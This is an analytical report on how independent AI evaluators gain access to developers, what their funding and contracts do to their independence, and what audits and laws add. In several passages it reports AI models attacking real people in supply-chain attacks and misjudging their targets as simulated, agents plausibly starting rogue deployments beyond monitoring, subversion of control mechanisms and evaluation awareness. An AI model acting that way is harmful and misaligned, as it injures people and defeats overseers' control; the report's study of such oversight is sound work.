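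On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions, which The Straits Times reports:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with those companies.
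- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture plainly fails the second condition, but there is no sign that it fails the other two. The conditions allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, and they don't cover free model access, donors with shares in a developer, or evaluators who hope to work for a developer. METR could therefore meet all three conditions and still depend on developers for its most important work.

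Anthropic partly agrees with the objection. It defends paying Accenture directly by citing the "importance and urgency of this work", but thinks a common fund or governments should provide the money in the long term. It also argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to use other evaluators and that Accenture will work with other developers. Accenture's size already makes it less dependent on Anthropic. Working with other developers would reduce that dependence further, but would also give Accenture more commercial relationships in the AI industry to protect.

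### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company still needs employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

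Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

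OpenAI rejected their account in a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI attributed the dismissals to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

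The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI had parted with the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. Contact with evaluators may well have played a part, but outsiders can't tell whether the employees broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule as a pretext. That depends on what they shared and what they had permission to share, and OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

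The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever side is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably say less. A tester may then write a milder report because it has learned less, without anyone asking it to change the report. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with each evaluator.

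Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. METR is one of the organisations in the pilots OpenAI announced in November, but its inclusion doesn't show whether employees now speak to it as openly as Korbak did.

### Pollution audits and bond ratings

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories must have an outside audit and traditionally hired their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

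About half of the factories, chosen at random, entered the new system. These factories no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

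Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the share at 59%, so auditors had wrongly cleared at least 52 of every 100 factories. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal variation between factories.

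The experiment is strong evidence because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. But they introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it is hard to tell which change helped most.

Who pays for a credit rating may by itself have affected the rating. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had already made the same switch. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that promised higher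 fees or had lower credit quality.

Comparing the same bonds rules out safer companies as the reason for the higher ratings. Those ratings weren't necessarily wrong, though, since Standard & Poor's could have been too strict before.

Neither study applies directly to METR or the government institutes, which don't earn fees from developers. Accenture's position is much closer to that of the old Gujarat auditors, because Anthropic chose it and pays for its work. The common fund that Anthropic favours would copy one part of the experiment, but if the developer could still choose its evaluator, an evaluator who wanted to be chosen again would still have a reason to be lenient.

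Assigning testers to developers at random would be difficult because there are so few AI testers, and a biology specialist can't replace an expert on scheming. But the shortage also gives testers some protection, because people would notice if a leading developer stopped working with METR, whereas a Gujarat factory could replace a strict auditor without attracting attention.

Repeat measurements seem the easiest part to copy. A second team could reread a random tenth of a tester's transcripts and publish how often it disagreed. This would catch lenient interpretation better than it would catch a lazy search, because the second team would see only the runs the first team had chosen to make. AI testers also have no standard as clear as Gujarat's emissions limit. Two honest teams might disagree about whether a transcript shows deception, so they would need to compare many transcripts before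 anyone could infer bias.

### Reputation and unwelcome findings

Defenders of the testers reply that testers depend on their reputation. Donors support METR because they believe its reports, and a government institute that covered up a dangerous flaw would be much less useful to ministers. Testers have also published findings that developers can't have welcomed, sometimes when the timing was awkward for the developers.

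The British institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks on 28 September, four days after Politico revealed the White House's request, and named the OpenAI model in the headline. This suggests that fear of losing access did not control what the institute published, since such fear should have kept it especially quiet that week.

The institute then published a critical report on an Anthropic model on 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident from July, when Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during one of the institute's hacking tests. The researchers recreated the test in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged,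 if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

This report is credible partly because the incident also embarrassed the institute. But that embarrassment gave the institute a motive to emphasise the model's failings rather than the institute's own precautions. Järviniemi and colleagues did, however, find similar behaviour in models from other developers, so their conclusion isn't specific to Anthropic.

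The institute's independence from its own government is harder to assess. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI industry may have disliked the letter, but Burnham asked the institute to publish it and used it to argue for an international agreement, so a report that contradicted a minister would be a better test.

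Published criticism shows that dependence doesn't silence testers completely. But readers see only the published reports, so they can't tell how many findings testers softened or left out. Concern for their public reputation also gives testers only a weak incentive to catch flaws that may never come to light. Testers also need to maintain a good reputation with developers, who decide whether to invite them back.

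How developers treat testers after a critical report is useful evidence of the testers' independence. OpenAI brought METR into its November pilots even though METR had helped expose the scale of the Hugging Face attack in August. In December, little more than two months after its damaging report on GPT-6 Astra, the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards disabled, which would normally require OpenAI's help. Both cases suggest that a tester can embarrass OpenAI and keep its access. Anthropic let METR publish several critical reviews and continued to work with it, but the public record doesn't show whether the British institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

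## Whether embedded evaluators or compulsory audits would certify more

A tester that depends on a developer for access can still learn more if the terms improve. METR tried new terms in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed how four companies used AI internally and was not tied to any model's release.

### Four companies and no launch date

Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chain of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

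METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

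METR didn't have to meet a launch deadline, so it could examine models that customers might never receive.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company had approved its first disclosure, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. METR wrote the private reports before it asked for approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's opinion of it and then left. Issuers have the same advantage when they see a credit rating before deciding whether to pay for it. There is no sign that any company left, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

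METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on METR's summary was harsher, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The lack of comparisons is probably the biggest loss for buyers, because someone choosing between Claude and Gemini needs to compare them.

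### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried a different arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

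METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. In April, the British institute had also been unable to check the repaired safeguards of GPT-5.5.

The visit was useful for finding flaws to repair, but much less useful as a certificate. In 16 weekdays, two people found flaws in a system that no test of a finished model would have examined. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

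### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have access much like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

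METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

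SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, which had drawn objections over the two companies' other business, was also at an early stage with more limited rights.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence about the company's models would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows this evidence to outsiders and has them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

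In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, published on the French site Clubic, Boero (2026) claimed in the headline that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. That claim is fair for METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still withhold the evidence behind them, and it can stop a first-tier evaluator from publishing anything. A buyer who reads that outsiders evaluated Claude would need to know the evaluator's tier to judge what a lack of bad news means.

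Developers were reluctant to offer these terms. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose limits on their access.

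### OpenAI's first phase

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase in which it gave four organisations separate assignments.

Apollo Research has six people working within OpenAI for four months. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are studying subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

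METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two had also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI models, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

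In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the fourth assignment, Goodfire's analysis of training runs for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but a company that might one day sell itself to the developer has an unusual reason to please it.

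OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

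Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can assess. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

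Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI turned off a monitor for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI won't attest to what the engineer described, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused an attestation that mattered, but not what the engineer said. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong about matters outside their own work. A reported refusal is also much more informative than ordinary silence, because readers know there was something to attest to.

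However, to ask for an attestation, Apollo may have to show OpenAI what employees have told it, and OpenAI might then guess who spoke. Employees who had recently seen OpenAI dismiss three colleagues after a dispute over contacts with outside safety organisations could reasonably hesitate to talk to Apollo.

| Arrangement | Time | Scope | Publication | Control the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
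| METR's report on four companies | One month | Risk from AI agents used internally | METR decides, using non-public facts the companies approved | Could leave silently before approving any facts |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary; redactions the evaluators can't disclose | Escorts and company devices |
| METR at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams can see | No veto; redactions METR can question | Chooses the evaluator |
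| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Four questions about subversion | Two reports; redactions; attestation rule | Chooses which employees can talk freely |

### Whether this is employee-like access

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, and thinks the company picked credible partners. But he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

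Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, gave more specific objections in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", but only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to them. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

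OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, argued that the company is sharing the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Ahmad's point is a fair defence of a narrow investigation. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo probably needs checkpoints and reward data more than years of chat messages. But the point doesn't address Von Arx's worry about problems that nobody thought to put on the list of claims. Apollo can't ask for an unapproved employee by name if it doesn't know that this person has something to tell. On the record so far, Mowshowitz is right that an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would not have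 ordinary employee access.

### What six people can cover

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six members. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. Six people who must read incident reports and training records while designing their own tests will leave things unread. In his experience of auditing large computer networks, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called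 the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

Auditors seldom try to read everything, which, as Krell rightly says, six people couldn't do. Suppose a company mishandled 10% of its safety incidents. A team that read 29 incident reports chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled incident. If the company mishandled only one incident in 1,000, the team would need to read about 3,000 reports for the same chance. At 25 reports per person per day, six people could do that in four weeks.

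The arithmetic works only if the evaluators can choose from a complete list of incidents and recognise a mishandled one from its written account. An incident that no one wrote up cannot be sampled, so the restrictions on Slack and staff conversations are more worrying than the size of the team. Apollo's six people have roughly 500 working days in total over four months, far more than the two researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring had. A small team with good access can therefore find serious problems, but it would struggle to show that a company has none.

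### The first results

The most substantial result of deep access so far is METR's investigation of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which was published on 5 November and came from outside the new programmes. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The two programmes are still young, and even if Apollo's team started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

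METR worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

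METR's headline number alone adds less than it seems to. On Anthropic's benchmark index, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7, well within that range, in its document on the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement.

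Two other parts of the work would have been hard to do from outside. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A tester who had only the finished model could not have found this. METR also dismissed informal employee polls as very weak evidence. Employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR could discount those estimates only because it knew how the company got them.

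thezvi, Mowshowitz's newsletter, adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That suggests the access changed the evaluators' minds, which is a reasonable test of whether access is worth having.

Readers outside the company gained less, because Anthropic's redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is serious here because the secret was what caused the speed-up. Deeper access may therefore add much more to what the evaluator knows than to what it can show anyone.

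### What higher assurance would require

Embedded evaluators gather evidence, but an audit also needs a criterion to judge it against and a defined degree of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how the evidence would have to change for an auditor to claim more.

A level 2 audit needs more non-public information than level 1, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole organisation. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor assumes progressively less. Depending on the level and the scope, the evidence could include the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

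Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call for research and pilots to make levels 3 and 4 feasible.

METR's November investigation probably came close to level 2, since METR had internal data and interviews and could check Anthropic's public statements against its private ones. METR also had a criterion, because Anthropic's own policy set a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Apollo's work at OpenAI examines a few claims in depth but doesn't try to cover the whole organisation. An auditor that published a fact based only on OpenAI's attestation would be at level 1 for that fact.

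Brundage and colleagues think more access won't be enough to make an audit trustworthy. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose that an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

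Their proposal on timing would matter most to a buyer. An audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. METR's report on the four companies already did part of this by stating that it applied to February and March 2026.

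### What the law adds

Contracts can provide all of this, but the developer can decline to renew them. Laws could give testers a right of access, set a standard to certify against, or do both.

The European Commission has the strongest right of access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code, so a developer could not exclude a tester it disliked simply by not inviting it back. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

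Ordinary testers gain less from the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test their models. They are exempt from using independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. METR couldn't use the Code to demand entry to a particular company. The Code also lets developers decide how much risk to accept, so evaluators have a procedure to follow but no common pass mark.

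Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly requirement would bring an auditor into the company even if the two were on bad terms, and the date would not depend on a product launch. It still wouldn't give METR or any other particular tester a right to do the work. Whether such an audit certifies safety depends on the criterion. If auditors check only that a developer follows its own safety plan, a company with an undemanding plan can pass easily. And if the developer picks and pays the auditor, the arrangement has the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

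The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and restricted their conflicts of interest. It set no standard for the models and gave auditors no right to enter a company.

SB 813, also from California, came closer to a real certificate. Its 2025 text would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. The bodies would have written the standards themselves, and developers would have chosen whether to take part, so the bill would have created a standard without a right of access. Developers could also have looked for the body with the easiest rules, which is the problem Bolton and colleagues found with competing rating agencies.

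California can also sue a developer, which can force it to hand over documents that no evaluator's contract covers. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state is trying to prove a case rather than to measure how safe the models are.

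The White House accord of September 2026 neither embeds evaluators nor makes audits compulsory. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It may still have had some influence, because OpenAI cites it as a reason for its assessments. But its effect is hard to separate from the effect of promises that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made more than two weeks before the signing. Government testers also depend on developers' consent under the executive order of June 2026.

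### When a certificate does harm

Some people who want more testing are wary of formal certificates, because an official seal could lead buyers to trust tests that are still weak. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that evaluation awareness could undermine the evidence a test provides. Legally requiring such a test every year would not make it better at detecting a deceptive model.

The worked example of 1,000 models shows how the damage could happen. When testers found 30% of the flaws, a model with a clean result still had a 14.9% chance of being flawed. If an official seal leads a hospital to assume that testers find 90%, the hospital will estimate the risk at 2.4%, about one-sixth of the true figure.

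The certificate does harm only when people rely on it in place of something better. If the hospital could run its own check that finds half of all flaws, that check alone would reduce the risk to 11.1%. If the hospital skips the check because it trusts the certificate, the risk is 14.9%, which is worse than if the certificate had never existed. If it uses both, and they miss flaws independently, the risk falls to 8%.

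There is some evidence that people over-rely on testers' names. Readers took METR for an auditor after two informal pilots, though no law or seal encouraged them to. Vague, informal testing had produced this false confidence. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR responded in part by calling for outside evaluators to have "formal arrangements and access commitments".

The objection is strongest against a certificate that a model is "safe", because no one can yet test for that reliably, and much weaker against narrower claims. An auditor with access to company records can check whether the version that testers examined is the one on sale, whether the promised filters are switched on, and whether the company reported its serious incidents. None of these checks requires a breakthrough in evaluation science. METR made findings of this kind when it discovered that Anthropic had counted a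 missing survey answer as a "no" and when it concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration.

Embedded evaluators can also avoid part of the problem of evaluation awareness. Apollo's third question at OpenAI concerns what models did during real internal work, when there was less to suggest a test. The prospect of monitoring might still improve a model's behavior, and its record inside OpenAI may not predict what it does for millions of customers. Even so, a tester who has eight days with a release candidate cannot produce the kind of evidence found in a year of logs from real work, however well designed the tests are.
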